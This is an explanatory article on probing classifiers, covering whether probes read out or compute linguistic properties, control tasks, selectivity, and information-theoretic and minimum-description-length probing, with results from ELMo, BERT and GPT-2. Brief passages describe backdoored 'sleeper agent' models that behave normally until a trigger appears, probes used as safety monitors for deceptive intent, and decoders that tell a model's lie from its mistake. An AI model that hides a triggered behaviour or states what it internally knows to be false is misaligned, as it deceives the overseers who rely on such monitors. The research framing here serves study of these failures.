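# Does a probe read information out of a neural network or compute it?

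## What a probe is, and why its success is hard to interpret

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it to the next. A language model computes one vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). These vectors are called the network's activations, or its representation of the input. Training determines what the individual numbers stand for, and a person who looks at a layer's hundreds of numbers learns almost nothing from them.

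A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a neural network's activations, while the network itself stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces the practice to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used the name "probe" for classifiers attached to every layer of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers measuring the temperature in many places at once. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from diagnostic tools to safety monitors that check a model's activations for signs of a high-stakes conversation or deceptive intent.

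### Training and scoring a probe

One example is part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A tagger needs some of the surrounding sentence because the same word can be different parts of speech, as "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love opera". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. Their labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags.

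They ran the treebank's sentences through ELMo, kept the vector that one layer produced for each word, and paired it with the word's correct tag. They trained the probe on the pairs from 39,832 sentences, adjusting its weights to maximise the probability it gave to the correct tags. Then they ran the trained probe on vectors from other sentences. The probe's accuracy is the share of words in those sentences that it tagged correctly.

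The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each of the 45 tags, it takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adds a constant. The softmax function then turns the 45 results into probabilities that add up to one. The output is softmax(Ah + b), where h is the vector, A is the table of weights and b holds the constants. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and g replaces every negative number by zero. The function g lets the probe respond to combinations of entries, and with enough hidden units the probe can approximate any continuous function of its input. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly, and their MLP probe, with 1,000 hidden units, reached 97.3%.

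Numbers like these need a baseline. Researchers commonly compare a probe with always guessing the most frequent tag. Many also probe a copy of the network with random weights, and such copies do better than one might expect. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. A linear classifier got 8% of the digits wrong on the raw image and about 2% wrong on the layers with random weights. The network had learned nothing, so the improvement came from a random transformation of the pixels that happened to make the digits easier to classify with a weighted sum.

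According to Belinkov's review, researchers have nonetheless taken high probe accuracy to show that a representation is high-quality, or that the information in it is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. They have taken low accuracy to show that the probed property is missing or unusable.

### The network's work or the probe's

If a probe tags 97% of words with the correct part of speech, that accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probe reads the tags out of ELMo's vectors or computes them. The probe reads them out if ELMo had already worked out each word's part of speech while processing the sentence, and the probe only had to find where in the vector the result was. The probe computes them if the vector held only information such as which word this is and which words are next to it, and the probe learned from tens of thousands of tagged sentences how to get from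 that information to a tag.

Hewitt and Liang expressed the worry by asking, "has the probe just learned the task?" They preferred to think of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a property that a representation encodes and one that can be computed from it. They also mention a worse possibility, that a very flexible probe may seem to find a property in pure noise, and they suspect that small test sets cause this illusion.

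Hewitt and Liang point out that a strong enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from activations that preserve the input completely, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activations. In principle, the probe could recover the sentence from the activations and tag it from scratch, as a program with no access to the network would. It would match the best possible tagger on any network of this kind, so its score would depend on how hard tagging is and not on the network. The same argument applies to any label that the text determines, including whether the number of letters is even.

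Real language models do seem to preserve their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard left-to-right transformer, the design behind most current language models, almost surely maps different prompts to different activations. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Real-analytic functions are very smooth, and each one is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing on it. The distance function is not zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct weights that separate the two prompts. The proof also shows that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot move the weights onto the thin set.

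They then looked for counterexamples among about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same final vector. They also showed how to recover a prompt from its vectors. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an algorithm can try candidates for the first token until the vector matches, then move on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, this recovered every token exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Someone could still engineer a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The proof also doesn't cover rounding the weights to fewer digits, although their tests with 4-bit and 8-bit weights found no collisions.

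Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same inversion problem, attributes the whole difficulty to computing the inverse efficiently. In a left-to-right model, though, the activations at a word preserve only the text up to that word. This matters for tagging, because the vector for "love" at the start of "love is blind" contains no information about the next two words.

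### Counting information in bits

Information theory seems a natural way to settle the question because it can measure how much one variable reveals about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proposes that probing should estimate this quantity, called mutual information.

It starts from entropy, the average number of bits that the best possible code spends on conveying a label T:

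H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of the value t and the sum runs over all values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A label with 16 equally likely values has 4 bits. For English words and a simpler set of 16 tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated 3.61 bits, a little under 4 because some tags are much commoner than others. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the representation R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

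I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody knows the true probabilities needed to calculate H(T | R), so researchers estimate it with a probe, which assigns its own probability q(t | r) to each tag t, given a vector r. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over the correct tags. A probability of one half for the correct tag gives 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. Cross-entropy equals H(T | R) plus a penalty, never negative, for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. It is therefore an upper limit on H(T | R), and subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information. When Pimentel and colleagues trained MLP probes on the multilingual version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, the best one had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on English tags. By that estimate, BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits in H(T). A better probe gives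 a tighter limit, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend training the strongest probe possible, though others dispute this.

Mutual information obeys a rule, the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

Applying a function to data can't add information about a label. Every layer of a network is a function of the layer before it, and the first layer is a function of the input, so no layer holds more information about a label than the input does. If the input can be recovered from the activations, they hold no less either. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a word's tag as the sentence itself. The same is true of any network that preserves its input, including one with random weights. Mutual information is therefore the same however much of the tagging the network has done, so it can't distinguish a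 probe that reads out the tag from one that computes it.

A given decoder may be able to extract more information about the object in a picture from later layers, even though the total information about the object can only stay level or shrink. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with many layers, Alain and Bengio found that a linear probe for the object was wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. They illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person standing in front of the lion could use only the photograph in time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense, these contain a great deal of information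 about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but they are useless to anyone with ordinary computing power.

The gap also appears in Pimentel and colleagues' measurements. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. A BERT vector determines which word it belongs to, so the fastText vector cannot contain more information about the tag. Yet in six of the eleven languages, their probes left more uncertainty about the tag with BERT than with fastText, though the difference in Telugu was tiny. In Basque, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to finite training data, and the Basque probe had only about 73,000 words to learn from. A measured cross-entropy therefore reflects what the probe learned as well as what the activations contain.

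### Two bits and their product

A toy case illustrates the difference between the two possibilities. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Representation A holds a and b, and representation B holds a, b and their product ab.

| a | b | ab | label: a differs from b | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
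| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and either representation determines it completely, so its mutual information with each is 1 bit. The product adds no information, because it can be computed from a and b. But it lets a linear probe on B compute the label exactly, with weights 1, 1 and −2, as the last column shows.

No weights do the same on A. Suppose that w₁a + w₂b exceeded some threshold c exactly when a and b differ. The sum is 0 in the first row, so c must be at least 0. The two middle rows require w₁ and w₂ each to exceed c, so their sum exceeds 2c, which is at least c. But the last row requires that sum to be at most c. At best, a linear probe gets three of A's four rows right. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a representation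 that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can hold much information about the label but little that a linear predictor can use.

An MLP probe solves A with two hidden units. One computes g(a + b), which equals a + b. The other computes g(a + b − 1), which equals the product ab, since it is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The label is the first minus twice the second. So an MLP probe scores 100% on both A and B, although on A it has to compute the product that B already contains. Even the linear probe does a little arithmetic on B, because no single entry of B is the label. The line between reading out and computing therefore depends on how much computation one still counts as reading out.

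### Whose conclusion the decoder reports

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a probe reads information or computes it. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector on the activations distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. A filter of this kind only has to flag triggered prompts, whether the model or the detector did the inferring.

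The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a model has concluded, rather than what is true or likely. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which aims to separate a model's beliefs from the reasoning it writes down, trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On multiple-choice questions, the probes predicted the model's final answer well above the chance rate of 28% while the model was still reading the question. The model may have already settled on an answer, but accuracy alone can't rule out that the probes had learned to guess the likely answer from features of the question.

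*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes another way to misinterpret a probe. Just before a model writes one of the options, a probe for the final answer may be detecting the option about to be written. The paper concludes that recovering an answer from activations is not, by itself, evidence that the model has decided. It adds that a failed probe does not prove that the model hasn't decided.

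The distinction between reading and computing matters more when a decoder is used to check a model's honesty. Suppose a model outputs a false statement, and its developers want to know whether it made a mistake or had the right answer in its activations and wrote something else. They train a decoder on statements that people have labeled true or false. A decoder that reads out the model's own classification of the statement can distinguish a lie from a mistake, but one that works out for itself whether the statement is true flags both alike. The two decoders may score equally well on every statement that people can check. They differ where the model has worked out something that the decoder cannot. There the second decoder outputs its own answer, and its users mistake it for the model's. Researchers who try to build reporters, components that answer questions about the information a model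 contains, face the hardest form of this problem.

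## Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang train it on a control task, a second task with randomly assigned answers. A network cannot have computed these answers while processing a sentence, so a probe that gets them right must have learned them during its own training.

### How to build a control task

In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assign each word type (each distinct word in the corpus) one of the 45 tags at random, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag. "Love" might be labeled a preposition in both "love is blind" and "they love opera". They draw the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the control task has about the same mix of common and rare labels as the real one. Then they train a new probe of the same design on the same ELMo vectors to predict the random tags.

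A word keeps the same random tag in every sentence, so a probe can do well on new sentences, but only by memorising each word's tag. It has to identify the word from its vector and output the tag that word had in training. Rules about nouns and verbs don't help. The probe can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, so its accuracy can be at most the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses.

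Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both tag 97% of words correctly, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 93%. The second probe can memorise a tag for almost every word. Because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, it could tag most of a text from the identity of each word alone. Its 97% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had computed anything about parts of speech. Selectivity measures only what a probe could have done, though, so this probe may still have read out tags that ELMo had computed.

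Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, which link each word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog chased a cat", the head of both "dog" and "cat" is "chased". The real task is to predict the position of each word's head. The control can't assign each word type a fixed random position, because some sentences would be too short to contain it. Instead, it randomly assigns each type one of three rules: attach to itself, attach to the first word of the sentence, or attach to the last. If "dog" gets the third rule, its head in the control task is the final word of every sentence in which it appears.

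For this task, the probe scores every pair of a word and a candidate head, and a softmax over the candidates turns the scores into probabilities. The simplest version is bilinear, meaning the score is a weighted sum of products of an entry from the word's vector and an entry from the candidate's vector. The MLP version takes the two vectors joined end to end as input.

### How much the probes memorised

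The table shows Hewitt and Liang's results, in percent, on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers. The default MLP has one hidden layer of 1,000 units. For the tuned probes, they picked settings by hand to keep both selectivity and accuracy on the real task high.

| Probe | Tagging: real | control | selectivity | Dependencies: real | control | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
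| Linear or bilinear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On tagging, the default MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small gain may come from its greater flexibility and not from anything in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, correctly predicting the arbitrary tags of 71.2% of words.

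On dependencies, the default MLP found more real heads than the bilinear probe but learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. A negative selectivity is possible because the two tasks are not equally hard. The control has only three rules, while a real head can be any other word in the sentence. Selectivity can therefore rank probes on one task, but a value of 6.6 on dependencies and one of 26.0 on tagging are not on the same scale. (The paper's prose gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, which in its results table belongs to the probe with dropout.)

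At the time, the most popular way to keep a probe simple was dropout, which sets a random share of its inputs and hidden values to zero at each training step. Dropout did little to make the MLP probes more selective, likely because it mainly stops a model from learning quirks of its training data that don't recur in the test data, and the random tags do recur. It did make the linear and bilinear probes more selective. For the bilinear probe, it raised selectivity more than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose in the tuned version.

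Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer worked much better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, its control accuracy on tagging fell by 12.2 points and its real accuracy by only 0.1. On dependencies, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut the MLP's control accuracy by 8.7 points and its real accuracy by 1.8. Training on 1% or 10% of the sentences also raised selectivity on tagging, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependencies. Stopping training early hardly affected tagging. None of the methods worked over a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP requires searching for the right settings.

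### Random networks and ELMo's second layer

The older check keeps the same task but probes a copy of the network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang report that a 2018 study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found almost the same tagging accuracy for untrained networks as for trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better when the probes had fewer training examples. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to predict neighbouring words and found that word identities were easiest to recover from the untrained networks. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage at tagging came from linguistic properties, not easier memorising.

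Hewitt and Liang put the two methods side by side. Their random baseline takes ELMo's own word vectors, which don't depend on context, and passes them through a recurrent network with random weights. These are the tagging results for the linear probe:

| Representation | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network over ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
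| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2 has the highest selectivity of the three, although its accuracy is lower than layer 1's and barely above the random network's. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 encodes nothing about parts of speech beyond what random mixing provides. Hewitt and Liang explain that layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use that to guess its tag. This is harder in layer 2, and they conclude that a probe that still reaches 96.6% there must rely on properties that emerged in the network.

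The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Control accuracy measures how well a probe can attach an arbitrary tag to each individual word, not how well it can use coarser facts, such as that a word ends in "-ing" or resembles other verbs. A layer could make individual words harder to identify but keep these coarser facts, and a probe could then infer the part-of-speech tag from them. Layer 2 also wasn't more selective with every probe, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent across all of them. On dependencies, the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

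### The network's share in control accuracy

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". If so, control accuracy measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting*, using the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

They compared a linear probe and an MLP probe with a method that attaches no separate classifier. This method gives GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question, and reads the answer from the model's prediction of the next token, among new symbols that stand for the tags. GPT-2's weights stay frozen. The only trained part is a prefix of 200 virtual tokens, which the method places before the input to steer the model towards the task. Li and colleagues ran all three methods on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, using real tags and, as in the earlier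 control, one random tag per distinct word. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | Trained: real | control | selectivity | Random weights: real | control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. It fell for all three methods when the weights were random, most of all for prompting. A probe can look up a word's random tag only if it can identify the word from the activations, which is easier in some networks than others.

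The two checks also disagreed about prompting. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which would make it the least trustworthy of the three methods. But it also learned the least from the random network, where it hardly beat always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trust the random-network result and regard prompting as the most selective method. They admit that they can't fully explain its behaviour, because the prefix has trainable parameters and a method that was simply weaker should also have done worse on the trained network. One possible explanation they give is that a prefix changes the processing inside the model's layers, which helps when those layers already do something useful and fails when they contain noise.

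Randomising the weights lowered control accuracy in GPT-2 but raised it in ELMo, from 71.2% on layer 1 to 75.7% on the random baseline. This is probably because Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters, while Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the network on top of them. A claim that a probe beats "a random network" therefore depends on how much of the network was random.

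Selectivity is still useful. Hewitt and Liang used the same kind of probe on each of ELMo's layers, so their comparison relies on control accuracy changing with the representation. But selectivity can rise either because the probe has less capacity to memorise or because the activations reveal less about which word they belong to. If a study changes both the probe and the network, its selectivity scores don't show which change was responsible. Researchers have proposed other comparisons, such as counting the bits a probe needs to learn each task, or applying a "control function" that alters the representation but keeps the labels the same.

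### A selective probe can still compute

Random tags test whether a probe can memorise. A probe can also get the right answer by learning a rule, which may take far fewer weights than memorising thousands of words. Suppose a model reads sentences such as "the keys is lost", in which the verb doesn't agree with its subject. Its activations at the verb have 200 entries, from which weighted sums can exactly recover a, which is 1 if the subject is plural, and b, which is 1 if the verb form is plural. The model has never computed whether a and b match.

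A researcher now trains an MLP probe to detect agreement errors, which occur exactly when a differs from b. This is the two-bit problem from earlier, which an MLP probe solves with two hidden units. The probe is always correct, but it computes the entire comparison between subject and verb itself.

Suppose the corpus has 20,000 equally common verb forms, and the control task gives each a random label of 0 or 1. The probe's two hidden units each have 200 weights and a constant, and its output has two weights and a constant, for a total of 405 parameters. To get every label right, the probe would have to fit about 49 independent random labels per parameter. It can fit some of the labels but nowhere near all, so its control accuracy will stay much nearer 50% than 100%. Since its accuracy on the real task is 100%, its selectivity will be more than 25 points, out of a maximum of about 50. By this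 measure it is a good probe, even though it computes the answer that the researcher wants to credit to the model.

The difference is less clear in real probes. Activations usually have more entries, so each hidden unit has more weights to memorise with. A few common words also make up much of any text, so a probe can score well on the control task by memorising only those. The 10-unit MLP that Hewitt and Liang trained on ELMo got 80.6% of the random tags right. Even so, cutting a hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removes much of the probe's capacity to memorise words but leaves more than enough units for a rule that needs two.

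Hewitt and Liang's error analysis contains a possible case of a probe combining features. They trained ten linear and ten MLP probes with default settings and compared their mistakes on tagging. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as with "rental" in "rental equipment". But it often labelled singular names that end in "s" as plural proper nouns, for example "Dataproducts", or "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.". They hypothesised that the MLP combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. They took this as a possible weakness of less selective probes. They didn't report whether the 10-unit MLP made the same mistakes, which it might, since combining two cues takes little capacity.

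Trained networks do contain features that are easy to read separately but hard to read in combination. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to keep track of a running product, such as the position of a square after a series of turns and flips. They report a case in which a linear probe could read each of two features that took the values +1 and −1. The product of the two features is −1 exactly when they differ, so it is the same function as an agreement error. A linear probe for the product scored 51.1%, about chance.

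Zhang and Li say the model had learned the product, and they use the case to warn against treating a failed linear probe as proof that information is missing. A linear probe would have wrongly suggested that the model hadn't learned the product. A small MLP could have recovered it, but would have done so just as well from a model that had learned only the two separate features. Low accuracy on a control task doesn't distinguish these cases, because the MLP doesn't memorise in either.

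### Text baselines and random projections in 2026

Two studies from 2026 use random labels for a different purpose and add other controls. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for five factors that psychologists consider important in judgments of blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. They wrote short stories that varied these factors and added stories adapted from online posts. They then trained linear probes on each model's activations just before it produced its own judgment. In the three larger models, the probes for intention and duty approached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

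Their random-label control shuffles the labels among the training stories but keeps the true labels for testing. The probes scored close to 50%. This control is a much weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which a word keeps its random tag in the test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising the tags. Any probe trained on shuffled labels and tested on true ones should score near chance, however powerful it is. The control can reveal faults in the procedure, such as test labels leaking into training, but it doesn't measure what the probe can memorise or compute.

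For the written stories, Yu and colleagues guarded against memorising in another way. They divided the stories into eight types of situation, such as a traffic accident or a food allergy, and tested each probe on a type absent from its training data, where details memorised from the training stories are of little use.

Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text alone. Its inputs were counts of all sequences of three to five characters, with less weight on sequences that occur in many stories. In the three larger models, the probes beat this classifier at most layers, but Yu and colleagues say they don't do so in every model and layer. A probe that does worse than the classifier gives no reason to think the model has worked anything out. Even when a probe does better, which suggests it has access to something less superficial than character sequences, it may have inferred intention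 from several cues that the model had never put together.

In their last control, Yu and colleagues multiplied each vector by a fixed random matrix, which compressed it to 64 numbers, and trained the probe on those. Probes trained on the full vectors generally did better. Yu and colleagues describe this control as a test of how much survives compression, not as a chance baseline, because the 64 numbers still contain part of the original information.

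Surface text matters even more in *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which tests whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The method trains a probe to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model has presumably never seen. If the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can separate them without relying on the model's memory. Braun therefore trains the same kind of probe on "nuisance" features of the text, including character sequences, length, the share of digits and punctuation, and the text's probability under an unrelated language model. Excess separability is the original probe's accuracy minus this baseline's. Random labels have a minor role, as Braun treats positive selectivity on them as a sign of a leak in the procedure.

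The subtraction turned out to be unreliable. Braun simulated activations with 96 entries for questions that the model had not memorised, and counted how often the method wrongly reported contamination. The intended rate was 5%, but the actual rate was 3% with 96 nuisance features, 53% with 400 and 98.8% with 1,200. The nuisance probe had to find the useful direction among more features with the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, and the difference between the two probes grew. The number of examples also matters. In one simulation, estimating the baseline from half as many questions raised the rate of false alarms from 6.7% to 21.7%. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids both problems because the real and random tags go with the same vectors, the same probe design and the same number of words.

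Braun responds by comparing the probe's accuracy across layers. The nuisance baseline is the same at every layer, so it cancels out. Because surface differences can become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers, the method also subtracts a layer-by-layer baseline, estimated by splitting the reference questions into two groups that differ in surface text. On real models, this estimate varied more than the statistic it was supposed to correct. The only apparently significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for that variation. Braun reports no contamination in any tested model, including some that others had contaminated on purpose.

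## Measuring the effort of decoding in bits

Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for probe settings that gave a useful gap between accuracy on the real and control tasks. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a count of bits that covers both the probe's mistakes and the effort of obtaining the probe. A probe that predicts well after a few hundred labels therefore scores better than one that needs a few hundred thousand, even if both reach the same accuracy.

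### Sending labels to Bob

Alice has the activations for a set of words and the correct label for each word. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, Alice can use short codes for the labels that the probe considers likely. The number of bits for n labels is then

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the activation vector for word i and yᵢ is its label. This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the words instead of averaged. Without a probe, Alice can treat all K possible labels as equally likely and spend log₂ K bits on each. Voita and Titov's training data has 950,028 words and 45 part-of-speech tags, so this would take about 5.2 million bits.

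Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the codelength must account for the probe as well as the labels. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised every label would bring the total to almost nothing. Voita and Titov calculate the codelength in two ways, both theoretical, without sending a message.

### Describing the probe

The direct way to count the bits is to describe the probe's weights and then send the labels. Voita and Titov's main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which makes about 2 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the weights would take about 66 million bits, more than twelve times as many as the labels take without any probe. Most of that precision is unnecessary, since many weights can change a lot without changing the predictions.

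The variational code describes each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must have a particular value and wide for the others. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from α. It is the number of bits needed to encode the probe. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β.

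Suppose the prior for one weight is uniform between −8 and 8. Describing the weight to within an interval of length 1 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and describing it to within an interval of length 1/64 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A weight that can take any value in the range needs no bits. Training minimises the total bits for the probe and the labels, so it makes a weight precise only if that saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights of zero, which lets training remove whole units from the probe.

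### Learning the probe together

The online code sends no weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. They also divide the labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first block without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, Alice encodes the third block, and so on. The total is

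L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Each probe has to predict labels it hasn't seen, so memorising the earlier ones only helps if something about them recurs.

Suppose 1,000 binary labels are split into blocks that end at the 10th, 100th and 1,000th labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each probe assigns its answers a probability equal to its accuracy. If a probe is right 95% of the time, encoding a label takes 0.074 bits when the probe is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, or 0.2864 bits on average.

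| Labels | Fast learner's accuracy | Bits | Slow learner's accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | no probe yet | 10 | no probe yet | 10 |
| 11–100 | 95% | 90 × 0.2864 = 25.8 | 50% | 90 × 1 = 90 |
| 101–1,000 | 98% | 900 × 0.1414 = 127.3 | 80% | 900 × 0.7219 = 649.7 |
| Total | | 163 | | 750 |

Now suppose that both learners reach 98% accuracy on new data after training on all 1,000 labels. A study that reported only final accuracy would find no difference between them, but the fast learner needs 163 bits to send the labels and the slow one needs 750, compared with 1,000 without a probe. Sending 1,000 labels with the final probe would take 141 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of an online code as the part that describes the probe, which here is 22 bits for the fast learner and 608 for the slow one.

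### Results on ELMo

ELMo is long out of date, but Voita and Titov's results on it show how the measure behaves. They used Hewitt and Liang's two tagging tasks, real and control. Accuracy is in percent and codelength in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | control | Variational code: real | control | Online code: real | control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
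| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies for the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the variational code is five and a half times as long for the random tags, at about 0.5 bits per word compared with 0.09 for the real ones. Variational training also left a much smaller probe for the real tags, with 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

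On layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, because only the real tags can depend on context, and the word vectors contain no information about context. The random tags still took more bits to encode, since the probe had to learn an arbitrary tag for every word.

Codelength on the real task still reflects word identity, though. The longer control codes on layer 2 fit Hewitt and Liang's explanation that words are harder to identify there. The code for the real tags is shorter on layer 1, but some of that advantage may come from the probe identifying the word and guessing its usual tag. Separating that part from the rest requires looking at codelengths on both the real and control tasks, just as it requires looking at both accuracies.

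Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter codelength. On layer 1, the variational code for the real tags stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits. The online code for the random tags varied more, from 477 to 790 kilobits, and was longest for the narrowest probes, which have the least capacity to memorise.

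Different random seeds also changed the ranking of layers by accuracy. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%). But the layers' codelengths stayed well separated across the five seeds tested.

### Untrained networks

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. They used seven tasks, including tagging, labelling grammatical relations and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe on the first layer was 97.8% accurate with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one. The variational codelength was 209 kilobits for the trained network and 273 kilobits for the random one.

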